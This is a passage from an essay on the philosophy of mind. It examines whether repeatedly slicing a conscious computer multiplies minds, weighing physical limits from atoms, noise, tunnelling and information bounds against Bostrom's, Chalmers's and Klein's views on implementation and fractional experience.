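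Since the cuts are parallel, the limit depends on how many atoms thick each component is in the direction that the cuts divide. Neighbouring sites on a silicon surface are 0.38 nanometres (nm, millionths of a millimetre) apart, according to Fuechsle, Miwa and colleagues (2012), in *Realisation of a single-atom transistor in silicon*. A silicon part 1 mm thick is therefore about 2.6 million sites across. Twenty-one rounds of halving would turn it into 2,097,152 slices, most of them one site thick and the rest two. A 22nd round would need 4.2 million sites. Copper atoms are closer together, at about 0.26 nm, but a millimetre of copper still has only about 3.8 million layers, slightly too few for 22 full rounds.

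Electrons would run out later than atoms, at least in the circuit from the first section. When its capacitor reaches the 2.5 volts that switch the transistor, it holds 2.5 microcoulombs of charge, or about 16 trillion electrons. After 21 rounds, each slice would still have more than 7 million of them. Getting down to one or two electrons per slice would take 43 rounds.

Doubling the thickness of a part allows only one more round of cutting, which is why a part millions of atoms thick allows only 21 rounds. The 33 rounds that gave 8.6 billion minds in the first section would need every component to be at least 3.3 metres thick at the start, even if slices one atom thick could work. Fifty rounds would need components about 430 kilometres thick, and 100 rounds would need about 51,000 light years, roughly half the width of the Milky Way.

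The insulating sheets also take up room. Cutting a part into 2,097,152 slices takes 2,097,151 sheets. If each is a single layer 0.38 nm thick, together they add up to 0.8 mm, nearly the thickness of the part itself. Sheets that thin would also leak current, so no real machine is likely to reach the limit of one atom per slice.

### Why only the width of a transistor is divisible

Most real switches start out far thinner than a millimetre. IEEE Spectrum's *These Transistor Gates Are Just One Carbon Atom Thick* explains that in a transistor, current flows from a source to a drain, and a voltage on the gate turns it on and off. The path between source and drain is called the channel. Its length is measured from source to drain, its thickness down from the gate, and its width across the flow.

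A cut across the length leaves the source in one piece and the drain in the other, so no current can flow through either. If the gate lies on top, a cut through the thickness leaves the lower piece with no gate to switch it. Only a cut that divides the width leaves each piece with a source, a drain, a channel between them and a gate above. The width of a transistor therefore corresponds to the depth of the pipes in the water computer.

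Reports of tiny transistors can mislead here because the record sizes are often for another dimension. IEEE Spectrum describes a gate with a record length of only about a third of a nanometre, the thickness of one layer of carbon atoms. IBM (2026) announced a "0.7 nm node" chip technology, but that label now refers to a manufacturing generation, not an exact physical dimension. The technology fits nearly 100 billion transistors on a chip the size of a fingernail. When IBM presented its "2 nm" chip in 2021, it counted a fingernail as 150 square millimetres, according to Semiconductor Digest. If IBM still uses that figure, the new transistors average about 1,500 square nanometres each, the area of a square with sides of about 39 nm.

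The "2 nm" transistor had three stacked sheets of silicon, each 40 nm wide and 5 nm thick, under a gate 12 nm long. Mallik, Christiansen and Dash (2026) report in *Breaking the width-scaling limit in high-performance atomically thin 2D nanoribbon transistors* that widths have stalled at about 40 to 50 nm across the industry. They attribute this to broken chemical bonds and roughness at the edges of the channel, which reduce the current. The edges have a greater effect on the current as the channel gets narrower.

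The number of halvings therefore depends on the starting width and on the narrowest slice that still works. The table uses three possible minimum widths. Mallik and colleagues have built a working channel 15 nm wide, and other researchers have built one 0.95 nm wide. The third width, 0.38 nm, is the spacing of the silicon sites.

| Narrowest working slice | Rounds from 1 mm | Slices | Rounds from 40 nm | Slices |
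|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 nm | 16 | 65,536 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.95 nm | 20 | 1,048,576 | 5 | 32 |
| 0.38 nm | 21 | 2,097,152 | 6 | 64 |

Even these few rounds assume a machine designed for slicing. In yttrium's circuit, the widths of all the transistors can point the same way, so parallel cuts divide every transistor. In an ordinary flat chip, the widths lie in the plane of the chip, so dividing a transistor and its wires leaves two strips side by side. Where a wire branches to the right, the left strip cannot reach the branch without crossing the right strip. An engineer could route the left strip over the right one, but that would be rewiring the machine, which the water computer was meant to avoid.

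### The smallest switches that work

Much of the recent progress on width has come from molybdenum disulfide, a semiconductor that forms sheets three atoms thick. In *Scaling Nanoribbon Transistors with Monolayer Transition Metal Dichalcogenides* (2025), Peña, Persson and colleagues made transistors from this family of materials with channels 25 to 30 nm in both length and width. *Scaling Two-Dimensional Semiconductor Nanoribbons for High-Performance Electronics* (2026) reports measurements on hundreds of devices, in which channels 35 nm wide switched better than channels 540 nm wide. Mallik and colleagues then made channels 15 nm wide from a sheet two layers thick. Their test devices needed high gate voltages, sometimes 60 volts or more, because the gate sat under 285 nm of insulator, but they expect a thinner insulator to bring this below 2 volts.

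These results favour thin slices, but they also undermine the assumption that half the width carries half the current. In the single-layer devices that Mallik and colleagues tested, current rose from about 35 to 110 microamps per micrometre of width as the channel narrowed from 50 to 30 nm, so the total current rose from about 1.75 to 3.3 microamps. If transistors behave like this while resistors do not, the voltages in a slice will differ from those in the original. A digital machine may tolerate some difference, because it only has to distinguish a 0 from a 1, but the designer could no longer count on every slice behaving exactly as the whole machine did.

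Graphene, a single layer of carbon atoms, allows much narrower channels. Llinas, Fairbrother and colleagues (2016) built switches around graphene ribbons nine atoms, or 0.95 nm, across (*Short-channel field effect transistors with 9-atom and 13-atom wide graphene nanoribbons*). The switches worked at room temperature, and the best carried about 100,000 times as much current when on as when off. But a ribbon's electrical properties change with its width. The band gap, the energy an electron needs before it can carry current, is larger in a ribbon 13 atoms wide than in one nine atoms wide, and smallest in one five atoms wide. So even if both pieces of a nine-atom ribbon survived being cut lengthwise, each would be a different material from the original.

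Fuechsle and colleagues built a transistor around a single phosphorus atom. They used the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope to place the atom in a silicon crystal between a source and a drain, with a control gate on either side. Electrons cross by hopping on and off the atom. Adding a second electron to it takes an extra 0.047 electronvolts, so at most gate voltages the number of electrons on the atom stays fixed and no current flows. At certain voltages an electron can hop on and off freely, and current flows. The device is therefore also a single-electron transistor, a switch that depends on the energy needed to add one electron. Fuechsle and colleagues measured it at about 0.05 degrees above absolute zero, because heat easily disturbs such a small energy step. *Room temperature single dopant atom quantum dot transistors in Si* describes a version that works at room temperature (290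 K) by trapping the electrons between barriers of silicon dioxide. In that version, adding an electron takes about 0.3 electronvolts, roughly six times as much.

Nobody can slice a switch that depends on one atom into two working switches. Each slice must also contain the whole device, and in Live Science's *How small can a transistor get?*, Persson and Peña point out that the rest of a single-atom device is still much larger than the atom. The gates in Fuechsle and colleagues' transistor are 54 nm from the atom on either side, so the complete switch is more than 108 nm across, well over twice the width of the silicon sheets in IBM's 2021 transistor. The nine-atom graphene ribbon also had metal electrodes 100 nm wide. Because of these sizes, the 0.95 nm and 0.38 nm rows of the table are optimistic guesses about future machines, and the 15 nm row is closer to what experiments support.

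A computer also needs many switches that work together. Semiconductor Today's *RISC processor based on 2D semiconductor FETs* (2025) describes a processor from Fudan University with 5,900 molybdenum disulfide transistors. It ran at 1,000 cycles per second on a 4-volt supply and correctly added 25 to 1946, then 53 to the result. Fudan University's *Chinese scientists develop atoms-thin chips to boost computational power* (2025) describes the processor as only a few atomic layers thick, but only the channels are that thin. They sit under 16 nm of insulation and several layers of wiring. The channels are also thin in the direction that slicing cannot use.

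A whole computer is much harder to manufacture than a single switch. About 99.92% of the team's transistors worked, but only 7% of its 64-bit registers, small memory units with 1,152 transistors each. The team blamed its cleanroom and tools, so the low yield is not a law of nature. Still, a slice has to keep all of its components working at once, so the width of the narrowest switch yet built is a poor guide to how narrow a computer could be.

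### What the limit does to the argument

The particle reply defeats the claim that physical cutting could produce infinitely many minds. The number would be finite whether the narrowest working slice is one atom wide or a thousand. Finding that electrons have smaller parts would change this only if those parts could themselves serve as wires and switches. Premise 4 is almost certainly false in our world.

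The reply also makes it less mysterious where the extra minds come from. If a component of width W must be at least w wide to work, slicing gives at most W/w computers, and an engineer could have built that many thin computers from the same matter to begin with. The maximum number of minds is therefore proportional to the amount of suitable matter, which partly satisfies the intuition that experience should bear some relation to matter. But below that maximum, the amount of matter still doesn't determine the number of minds. The same millimetre of silicon could support one mind or 65,536, depending only on where the insulation is.

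A limit of 65,536 minds is unlikely to reassure anyone who finds it absurd that cutting a computer could create a city's worth of conscious beings. The number also still doubles suddenly at each cut. In the water computer, the first sheet divides a stream so thick that the size of a molecule doesn't affect whether both halves work. If the appearance of a second mind at that moment is a problem for computationalism, a limit on later cuts doesn't solve it.

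### A world of endlessly divisible matter

A defender of the argument can also ask why the make-up of our matter is relevant. If computationalism is a truth about what minds are, it should also hold in other possible worlds, including ones where matter can be divided without limit.

Philosophers call such matter "gunk", a term from David Lewis. *Van Inwagen and the Possibility of Gunk* (Sider 1993) defines an object as made of gunk if every part of it has smaller parts. A line can also be divided forever, but it isn't gunk because it contains points, which have no parts. Slicing would work equally well on matter made of points or gunk. *Gunk as you never knew it* (Oxford University Press, 2017) distinguishes matter that someone could always divide further, as Aristotle believed, from matter that is already divided without end, as Leibniz believed. Premise 4 needs only Aristotle's version.

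Sider used gunk to argue against the philosopher Peter van Inwagen, who held that the only material objects are living things and particles without parts. On that view there are strictly no tables, only particles in the arrangement we call a table. A lifeless world of gunk would then contain no material objects at all, although such a world could surely contain a giant sphere. The argument doesn't require our own world to contain gunk, because van Inwagen meant his thesis as a necessary truth, which one possible exception is enough to refute.

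The same strategy works for slicing. In an imagined world where metal, insulation and electric charge are all continuous and the formulas for resistance and capacitance hold at every scale, the sliced circuit from the first section would keep its voltages and timing through any number of cuts. The sheets would also fit. If those in each round are a quarter as thick as those in the round before, their total thickness never exceeds twice that of the first. Someone who halved the computer, set one half aside each time, and completed the series would have infinitely many working computers and, on the token view, infinitely many minds.

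Gunk alone would not be enough, because the physical laws of its world would also have to let the computer keep working after each cut. In a continuous but viscous fluid, the average speed of flow between two plates falls with the square of the gap, so a stream a thousand times thinner moves a million times more slowly under the same pressure. The water computer would therefore fail even in a world of gunk unless its water flowed without friction. The electrical version is a better choice, and its description doesn't seem contradictory.

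Sider argues that gunk, matter that divides without end, is possible. Scientists found parts inside atoms and then inside protons, and the hypothesis that this would go on forever was once legitimate. He holds that a metaphysical theory should not declare a legitimate scientific hypothesis impossible. Hawthorne and Weatherson note in *Chopping Up Gunk* that supposedly indivisible particles have repeatedly turned out to be divisible. This history is some reason to take the possibility of gunk seriously, but it is weak evidence that our own matter is gunk, and Oxford University Press' article finds no empirical justification for that idea.

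A computationalist could say that computation is enough for a mind only in worlds made of particles. Sider considers a similar restriction of van Inwagen's view and replies that van Inwagen's arguments against rival views never mention gunk, which is matter whose parts all have smaller parts. If those arguments fail in gunk worlds, they give no support in ours either. Computationalism has the same problem, because Chalmers's argument about replacing a brain with silicon piece by piece does not depend on whether silicon has smallest parts. If it works in our world, it should also work for a machine made of gunk.

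Another fallback position draws on an objection that Sider discusses in a footnote. Many philosophers think that water is necessarily H₂O, so a liquid that looked just like water but had a different microscopic structure would not be water. Perhaps a machine made of gunk would similarly lack a mind, however well it computed. This reply is open to a biological naturalist but not to a computationalist, who thinks a machine's material is irrelevant to whether it has a mind.

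The safer course for a computationalist is to accept that if matter were endlessly divisible ("gunk"), one computer really could become infinitely many minds. The comparison with Sider's argument fails here because it is hard to deny that a world of gunk could contain a sphere, whereas nobody has shown that a kilogram of gunk could not contain infinitely many minds. Bostrom's weaker form of computationalism avoids the problem because it makes no claim about worlds with other laws, but it therefore no longer explains what minds are.

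So gunk leaves the infinite version of the argument possible, but probably adds little force to it. Someone who accepts that one cut makes a second mind has no obvious reason to call the infinite case impossible, and for anyone who can't accept that, a single sheet through an ordinary pipe already raises the problem.

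## What do noise and quantum effects do to a very thin computer?

A slice may well fail before its atoms run out, contrary to what the atom-counting limit assumes. Thin wires hold few electrons, so random changes in their number matter more, and electrons can pass straight through a thin insulator. If these effects cause enough errors, premise 2 of the argument is false for that slice. Slices just short of that point may run the program only unreliably, and it is not obvious how many minds they have.

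### Fewer electrons, more noise

If an average of N electrons makes the difference between a 0 and a 1 in a switch, and each electron comes and goes independently, their number typically varies by about √N, or 1/√N of the average. A million electrons vary by about a thousand, or 0.1%. After 14 halvings, about 61 electrons remain, and they vary by about 8, or 13%.

This simple model exaggerates the noise, because electrons repel one another, and each extra electron makes it harder for the next to arrive. Szkopek, Roychowdhury and colleagues (2011), in *Physical Fault Tolerance of Nanoelectronics*, use a better formula for the variance (the square of the typical variation):

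variance = kTC/e²

Here C is the capacitance, T the temperature, e the charge of an electron, and k Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At a voltage V, N equals CV/e, so the variance is N × kT/eV. At room temperature and 1 volt that is about 0.026N, compared with N in the simple model. The number of electrons, 61, therefore varies by about 1.3, or 2%, which is about a sixth of what the simple model predicts. Both formulas become unreliable when only a few electrons are left, because the charge then changes in large steps.

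A 2% variation does not harm a digital circuit. Szkopek and colleagues explain that an ordinary logic gate in effect takes a majority vote among its electrons. Two sets of transistors compete to charge the output, and the stronger set pushes it to a full 0 or a full 1. At 1 volt, this removes any fluctuation smaller than about 45% of N. The chance of a larger fluctuation falls exponentially as N grows, and 16 to 24 electrons are enough to keep errors to about one in 10²⁷ operations.

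To see what such rates would mean for a mind, we can borrow some rough figures for the brain. The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, assumed 10 trillion basic units, each acting 10 times a second. That makes 10¹⁴ operations a second. If the uncut machine has a million electrons per switch and runs at 1 volt, the formula gives these results:

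| Halvings | Electrons per switch | Chance of error per operation | Errors in each slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 61 | about 10⁻¹⁰⁷ | effectively none |
| 16 | 15 | 2 × 10⁻²⁸ | one in about 1.6 million years |
| 17 | 7.6 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | one every 3 seconds or so |
| 18 | 3.8 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | about 2 million a second |

Two more rounds of division turn an almost error-free machine into an unusable one. Real machines would fail somewhat earlier, since Szkopek and colleagues leave out charged defects, extra heat and interference from neighbouring wires.

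But a circuit can run out of atoms before noise stops the cutting. If the parts of the circuit from the first section are 1 mm thick, its atoms run out after 21 rounds, while electron noise would not affect it until about the 40th. Forecasts about noise also have a poor record. *End of Moore's law* (2002) warned that thermal noise might abruptly halt the shrinking of chips within six to eight years, but chips have kept shrinking since.

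### Leaks through the divider

In classical physics, an electron without enough energy to cross an insulator stays on its own side. In quantum mechanics it has some chance of appearing on the other side anyway, which physicists call tunnelling. For a barrier of width a that stands an energy E above the electron's own, the chance at each attempt is roughly

exp(−2a√(2mE)/ħ)

where m is the electron's mass and ħ is the reduced Planck constant. With a barrier of 1 electronvolt, the chance is about 2% for a sheet 0.38 nm thick, one in 28,000 for 1 nm, and one in 22 trillion for 3 nm.

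While the two halves of a computer carry the same values, tunnelling has no net effect, because equal numbers of electrons cross in each direction. But if the front wire carried a 1 and the back wire a 0, current would leak between them and might bring both to the same value. In that case the halves would lack counterfactual independence and would be one wide computer again.

A digital circuit can ignore a leak that is small compared with the current driving each wire. Each round of cutting halves that current but leaves the area where neighbouring slices face each other unchanged, so the leak doubles relative to the current. The leak also falls exponentially with the thickness of the insulation. With a barrier of 1 electronvolt, another 0.07 nm of insulation halves the leak, so the 21st round of cutting needs only about 1.4 nm more than the first. Tunnelling therefore sets no minimum thickness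 for a slice, but the insulation takes up space. Cutting a part 1 mm thick into 2,097,152 slices separated by 3 nm sheets would take 6.3 mm of insulation.

Electrons can also tunnel inside a switch, from source to drain. Zhirnov, Cavin and colleagues (2003), in *Limits to Binary Logic Switch Scaling*, model a switch as two wells with a barrier between them, and find that a barrier narrower than about 5 nm has to be noticeably higher to keep the electron in place. Slicing doesn't make this worse, because it divides the transistor's width and doesn't change the distance from source to drain.

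### The energy needed to erase a bit

Landauer's principle, named after the physicist Rolf Landauer, sets a minimum on the heat that a computer gives off when it erases one bit:

E = kT ln 2

Erasing a bit takes a memory cell that could be in either of two states and leaves it in one. The cell's entropy falls by k ln 2, so the surroundings must gain at least that much entropy, which means they must absorb at least kT ln 2 of heat. At room temperature this minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, or 0.018 electronvolts. According to *Bridging the Band Gap* (2021), experiments confirmed the limit in 2012 and a quantum version of it in 2018.

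The principle limits erasures, and it limits the number of machines only once we fix how much power they share and how fast they erase. If k slices share a power supply of P watts and each erases b bits a second, then

k ≤ P/(b × kT ln 2),

where the k on the right is Boltzmann's constant. With 100 watts and 10¹⁴ erasures a second, each slice needs at least 0.29 microwatts, so the supply could run about 350 million slices. That would allow 28 rounds of cutting.

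No working computer could get close to this. If the barrier in a switch is only kT ln 2 high, heat alone carries the electron over it half the time, and Zhirnov and colleagues note that tunnelling pushes the error rate above 50%. A reliable switch with 16 electrons at 1 volt uses about 16 electronvolts per operation, roughly 900 times Landauer's minimum. With such switches, 100 watts would run about 390,000 slices.

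The ceiling also rises with more power, or if the program runs more slowly or at a lower temperature. Landauer's argument applies to machines that discard information, and *Bennett clocking of quantum dot cellular automata* describes a circuit that avoids most of the resulting energy loss by holding its bits in place until it has finished a block of computation, then erasing them in reverse order.

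Combining Landauer's minimum with Heisenberg's uncertainty principle gives a smallest size for a switch, which *Fundamental Limits to Moore's Law* (2015) puts at 1.5 nm. This isn't a hard limit, since *Physical limits on binary logic switch scaling* (Lent, Liu and Timler, 2004) mentions notably smaller molecular designs. Heat would be the more pressing problem. Switches of 1.5 nm, packed as tightly as possible and running at full speed, would give off 3.7 megawatts per square centimetre, about 600 times as much as the surface of the Sun. Slicing itself adds no heat, because the slices share the current that the original machine drew.

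### How much information fits in a region

The Bekenstein bound, from the physicist Jacob Bekenstein, limits the information I, in bits, that a system of radius R and total energy E can hold:

I < 2πRE/(ħc ln 2)

Here c is the speed of light, and E includes the energy equivalent of the system's mass. Bekenstein derives the bound in *The Limits of Information* by imagining a memory device lowered gently into a black hole. The device's entropy disappears from view. If total entropy never decreases, the black hole's entropy, which is proportional to its surface area, has to grow by at least as much. The smallest possible growth depends only on R and E, so R and E limit how much information the device could have held. For a cube of ordinary material 1 cm across, the limit is about 10³⁸ bits.

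Suppose that each conscious machine needs 10¹³ bits of memory, one for each of von Neumann's basic units. The cube could then hold at most 10³⁸/10¹³ = 10²⁵ separate machines, the number produced by 83 rounds of cutting. This limit depends on counterfactual independence, meaning that each slice could run on its own input. Slices running in perfect step all store the same 10¹³ bits, so extra slices add no information. But if the slices could run on different inputs, their memories could all be in different states, and the cube must be able to store every combination of those states.

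This bound is extremely loose as a practical limit. Bekenstein estimates that foreseeable technology could store about 10²⁰ bits in the cube, enough for only 10 million machines. *Ultimate physical limits to computation* also warns that computers may never reach such limits. But unlike the particle reply, the bound would hold even if electrons turned out to have endless smaller parts that could serve as switches. The number of separate machines would still be finite, because Bekenstein's reasoning relies on gravity, and everything with energy gravitates, at every level of structure.

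The bound assumes that both space and energy are limited. *Complexity, action, and black holes* (2015) points out that a fixed amount of energy can hold any amount of information if the box is large enough. In *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?* (2023), Hayden and Wang also call the idea that the bound limits information in general "folklore rather than established fact". The version that physicists have proved concerns how well someone can tell a state of matter from empty space, and Hayden and Wang found that an exotic quantum resource, the zero-bit, can escape the bound when only the receiver is confined to a region. The bound is better supported for the ordinary bits that a digital computer stores. It is also specific to our world. Its formula has ħ in the denominator, so a world of gunk without quantum effects would have no such limit.

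### Why error correction can't rescue the thinnest slices

An engineer might hope to save the failing slices with error correction. Von Neumann showed how to build a reliable machine from unreliable parts, and the method shows why this would not help. The simplest version runs three copies of a machine and takes a majority vote. If each copy is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, and the voting component itself fails with probability ε, the result is wrong with probability

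ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

With η at 5% and ε at 1%, the error falls to 1.7%. But if ε is one in six or more, repeated voting moves the error towards 50%.

For long computations, von Neumann replaced every wire with a bundle of many wires. The bundle stands for 1 if at least 93% of its wires are on, and for 0 if at most 7% are. Extra components keep pushing the share of wires that are on back towards 0% or 100%. This works only if each component errs less than about 1.07% of the time. Von Neumann calculated that at an error rate of 0.5%, a machine of 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between failures. Most demanding tasks would need bundles of around 20,000 wires, and three times that number of components for each one in the original design.

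If a computer were cut into 65,536 slices so thin that their gates erred 0.5% of the time, no slice could run a long program alone. Von Neumann's method would replace each original component with about 60,000, so all the slices together would yield one reliable computer. The wires in each bundle would also have to feed into one another, so the slices would no longer be independent. Gács (1986) makes the general point that reliable computation with unreliable components must use massive parallelism. Parallel parts used for error correction can't also serve as separate computers.

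A thick gate already uses its electrons in this way, and Szkopek and colleagues find that its built-in vote is more efficient than von Neumann's wiring. So some of a component's thickness is useful, but most of it is more than the machine needs. Noise therefore limits only the last few cuts. Going from 61 electrons to 31, for example, raises the chance of an error from about 10⁻¹⁰⁷ to about 10⁻⁵⁴, which is still negligible.

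### Bostrom's leaky insulator

A slice of the computer may work only unreliably. Bostrom approaches such cases by asking when a second mind appears as a divider goes into the computer. If the divider insulates one component at a time, a single duplicated gate is far too simple to have an experience, but once a large part of the circuit runs separately for long enough, a fragment of the experience exists twice. As the insulated part grows, more of the experience is duplicated, with each fragment either fully duplicated or not duplicated at all.

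Alternatively, someone could put a very thin insulator through every component at once and gradually thicken it. Bostrom models this insulator as a set of devices that each let a signal across with probability P. (A real insulator would instead leak a small, steady current.) At P = 1 there is one computer, and at P = 0 there are two. If the devices reset constantly and P is fairly large, the halves keep linking up and can't act independently. But every device might, by chance, stay shut for an entire run. With P at 1% and only 1,000 chances for a link, this happens about once in 23,000 runs. The halves are separate during such a run, but nothing guaranteed that they would be. Bostrom wonders whether there might then be a fractional number of experiences, such as 1.78.

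### A computer that works by luck

The same puzzle arises for a single computer, so rejecting the token view doesn't avoid it. Suppose each AND gate follows its rule 95% of the time and otherwise gives a random output. Such a computer will normally make errors, but Bostrom is interested in the rare run in which it makes none.

When a computer with unreliable gates produces the right outputs, whether it ran the program may depend on how it got them. Each gate might have a dependable core that a random device sometimes disables. Bostrom thinks we may say that the machine ran the program if no core was disabled during the run, but that it only mimicked the program if some were disabled and their random outputs happened to be correct. The hard case is a gate that has no dependable core and inherently gives the right output with probability 99%.

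Bostrom imagines a series of computers, ranging from one that is perfectly reliable to one whose gates give random outputs, and considers a run on each in which every gate happens to give the correct output. The first computer runs the program, but the last does not. If there were a sharp cut-off between them, a tiny change in reliability would eliminate the whole experience, which Bostrom finds implausible. The computers in between also can't have only some fragments of the experience, because all their parts are equally unreliable. Bostrom concludes that the whole experience can exist to a greater or lesser degree, and that a computer might have 0.85 of a mind.

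A fractional mind's experience is as intense as a whole mind's, but there is less of it. If the quantity of a pain drops from 1 to 0.3, the pain feels exactly the same, and there is less of it in the way that there is less pain when one person has it instead of two. The fractional case is harder to picture because there are no separate people to count. Bostrom compares quantity of experience to length, which doesn't have to come in whole numbers. This comparison assumes that experience has an amount, which a sceptic would dispute.

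Bostrom gives no rule for turning reliability into a fraction, and an error-free run is far less likely than the example suggests. Gates that are right 99% of the time would complete a million operations without an error about once in 10⁴³⁶⁵ attempts. To have an even chance of completing 10¹⁴ operations without an error, a machine needs an error rate below 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ per operation, and gates that accurate are hardly unreliable. A real failing slice would almost always make errors. If its program tolerates a few errors, as brains evidently do, the slice may have a slightly different experience, but if the errors accumulate it will presumably have none.

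### No mind, or no fact of the matter

Someone who rejects fractions can say that a lucky run is only a series of accidents that resembles an implementation. Chalmers's definition gives this some support, since it requires each state to reliably cause the next. But then we have to say how reliable the causation must be, and any exact figure brings back the sharp cut-off.

Another option is that there is no fact about whether computers in the middle have a mind. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025) defend a similar position in *Counting Subjects*, where they argue that the number of conscious subjects can be indeterminate or lie between whole numbers. Bostrom replies that our ordinary concept of a mind is too coarse for such cases, and that fractions could refine it.

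That proposal seems reasonable, but the argument against a sharp cut-off doesn't establish it. Someone who loses one hair at a time goes bald without crossing a sharp line, and we call the stages in between borderline rather than say that there are 0.85 bald people. Still, a fraction would be more useful than "there is no fact of the matter" to anyone deciding how much effort to put into relieving the pain of a failing slice.

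### Could experience fade without anyone noticing?

Fractional minds also matter for premise 1, because they weaken one of Chalmers's arguments for computationalism. Chalmers imagines surgeons replacing Joe's neurons with silicon chips, one at a time. If silicon can't support experience, Joe's experience presumably fades. Halfway through, he would sincerely report seeing bright red while experiencing a tepid pink. Chalmers finds it implausible that a rational, attentive person could be so wrong, and concludes that the experience doesn't fade. In the philosopher John Searle's version, you would feel yourself going blind and hear your own voice, out of your control, say that you see red.

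On both accounts, the quality of the experience changes. Bostrom proposes instead that Joe's red stays just as bright while its quantity falls from 1 towards 0. Joe then makes no mistake, because there is no change in quality to notice. This removes Chalmers's reason for ruling out fading, though Bostrom adds that Chalmers's conclusion may still be true on other grounds. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, calls Chalmers's argument the strongest for the view that a mind's material doesn't matter, but thinks it can be resisted.

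Bostrom's reply is incomplete, however, because the fractions in his examples come from unreliable or partly separated components, whereas Joe's chips are as reliable as the neurons they replace. A critic of Chalmers still has to explain why the quantity of experience should fall in Joe's case.

### How many minds do failing slices add up to?

The three readings give different totals as the slices get thinner. Suppose that slices work perfectly up to 16 rounds of cutting, and that the next three rounds leave each slice with 0.85, 0.3 and 0.02 of a mind. These fractions are invented for illustration. "No implementation" here means that a slice counts only if it is practically free of errors.

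| Rounds | Slices | Total with fractions | Total if failing slices implement nothing | Total if there is no fact of the matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 65,536 | 65,536 | 65,536 | 65,536 |
| 17 | 131,072 | about 111,400 | 0 | indefinite, at most 131,072 |
| 18 | 262,144 | about 78,600 | 0 | indefinite, at most 262,144 |
| 19 | 524,288 | about 10,500 | 0 | indefinite, at most 524,288 |

The total number of minds stays finite on each of these readings. If a slice can have a fraction of a mind, another cut raises the total only when each new slice has more than half as much of a mind as the slice it came from, so the total rises to a peak and then falls. If failing slices implement nothing, the total drops from 65,536 to zero in one round of cuts. If it can be indeterminate whether a slice has a mind, the total stops having a definite value until the slices are so bad that they clearly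 have no minds.

For a type theorist who counts any difference as a new mind, noise can instead increase the number of minds. Slices that make different errors no longer match, so if the program still works despite the errors, 17 rounds of cutting could give 131,072 minds where 16 rounds gave one.

Counting fractions of a mind makes the first cut less abrupt, because the number of minds can rise smoothly as the insulator thickens, but the number still reaches two. The total would stay at one only if each half had half a mind, as it would if we weighted minds by their matter. Noise doesn't support that weighting, because the halves of a thick computer are practically as reliable as the whole.

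## Does a division made only in thought produce new minds?

Atoms, noise and leaks limit how many times someone can physically cut a computer, but anyone can keep picturing lines that divide a wire into halves, then quarters, and so on. On the one-mind view, these imagined lines change nothing, so an uncut computer has one mind. The already-many view is that each half of an uncut computer is already running the program, so the extra minds were there before anyone cut the machine or thought of cutting it.

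A defender of either view might say that slicing is "only conceptual", which makes the two easy to confuse. A one-mind theorist would mean that imagined slices are not real computers, while an already-many theorist would mean that a real cut adds nothing, because the computers on either side of it already existed. Campero and colleagues raise the already-many view when they ask whether slicing needs an insulator, and Kent's remark about mentally subdividing each wire suggests the same view. The disagreement matters only on the token view, since a type theorist counts identical halves as one mind either way.

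The limits on cutting determine the number of minds only on the one-mind view. If a slice must be at least 15 nm wide to work, repeatedly halving a silicon machine with parts 1 mm thick produces at most 65,536 minds. On the already-many view, the same machine might contain 2.6 million minds without any cutting, one for each atomic site across the thickness of its parts, or more if the strips can overlap. An imagined strip of wire can be this thin because it needs no insulation and the material on either side keeps it at the right voltage, so it avoids the leaks and noise that would ruin a separate slice that thin.

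### Where Bostrom puts the second mind

Bostrom defends the one-mind view with a copper wire from a computer that is running a conscious program. The wire goes through four steps:

1. Signals travel along the wire as the program runs.
2. Someone imagines a plane along the axis of the wire. No current crosses it.
3. Someone inserts a thin insulating sheet where the imaginary plane was.
4. Someone cuts through the insulator and moves the two halves of the wire far apart.

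The same steps work for memory cells and logic gates, so the process ends with two complete computers. Bostrom supposes that the strength of a signal does not affect the computation. Even so, step 4 includes adjusting the power supply so that each computer has the same current and voltage as the original.

According to Bostrom, there is one stream of experience in step 1 and, on the token view, there are two after step 4. Imagining a plane through the wire doesn't change the wire, so the second stream can't begin in step 2. Step 4 only moves apart two conductors that already work separately, so the second stream must begin when the insulating sheet is inserted.

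The sheet gives the halves counterfactual independence, because it changes what they would do if something treated them differently. In step 2, if an obstacle blocked the upper half of the wire, current would flow around it through the lower half. After step 3, the sheet would prevent this, and each half would compute on its own input if the inputs differed.

Suppose the two halves of the capacitor in the first section's circuit have a capacitance of 0.5 µF each, and a fault leaves the front half at 5 volts and the back half at 0. With a sheet between them, the front half still represents a 1 and the back half a 0. Without the sheet, charge flows sideways until both halves are at 2.5 volts, the point where the transistor switches, and both values are lost. If the front part had only 30% of the capacitance, both parts would settle at 1.5 volts and the 1 would be lost.

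Bostrom's process of elimination doesn't count against the already-many view, because it assumes that step 1 has only one stream. Someone who thinks there were two all along can agree that imagining a plane changes nothing. The case against the already-many view therefore rests on counterfactual independence. Bostrom is cautious about this, writing that "something like" it seems crucial in telling minds apart.

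Chalmers's definition of implementation partly supports Bostrom. It requires a system to follow every rule of the program, including the rules for inputs that never arrive. The front half of an uncut computer does so only while the back half is in the same state. An already-many theorist can reply that every computer depends on outside conditions, as a laptop depends on mains power. But the mains voltage stays the same whatever the laptop is computing, whereas the back half must change state whenever the front half does, and always to the same state. The front half therefore looks more like part of a larger machine than a machine with a power supply.

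### What half a wire is disposed to do

The philosopher Colin Klein explains computation in terms of dispositions, which are tendencies an object has even when it isn't showing them. A glass, for example, is fragile even while it sits on a shelf. Bostrom, citing a 2004 version of Klein's account, argues that the doubling happens at step 3 on this account too. Before the sheet goes in, the upper and lower halves of the wire have no separate dispositions to conduct or block a signal. Afterwards, each half of the computer has a full set of parts with their own dispositions.

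Klein (2008), in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, uses the account to answer an objection to computationalism. Consciousness seems to depend on what a system is actually doing, but whether the system runs a program seems to depend on its structure, including idle parts. If someone removes a gate that a run would never use, the run goes exactly as it would have gone, but the machine no longer follows every rule of the program. A computationalist who requires it to follow every rule would have to say that removing an idle gate could remove the experience. Klein replies that computing depends entirely on changes in the material's intrinsic properties, roughly those it has regardless of its surroundings. On this view, computation doesn't need the idle structure, and a system can run a program on some inputs without being able to run it on all of them.

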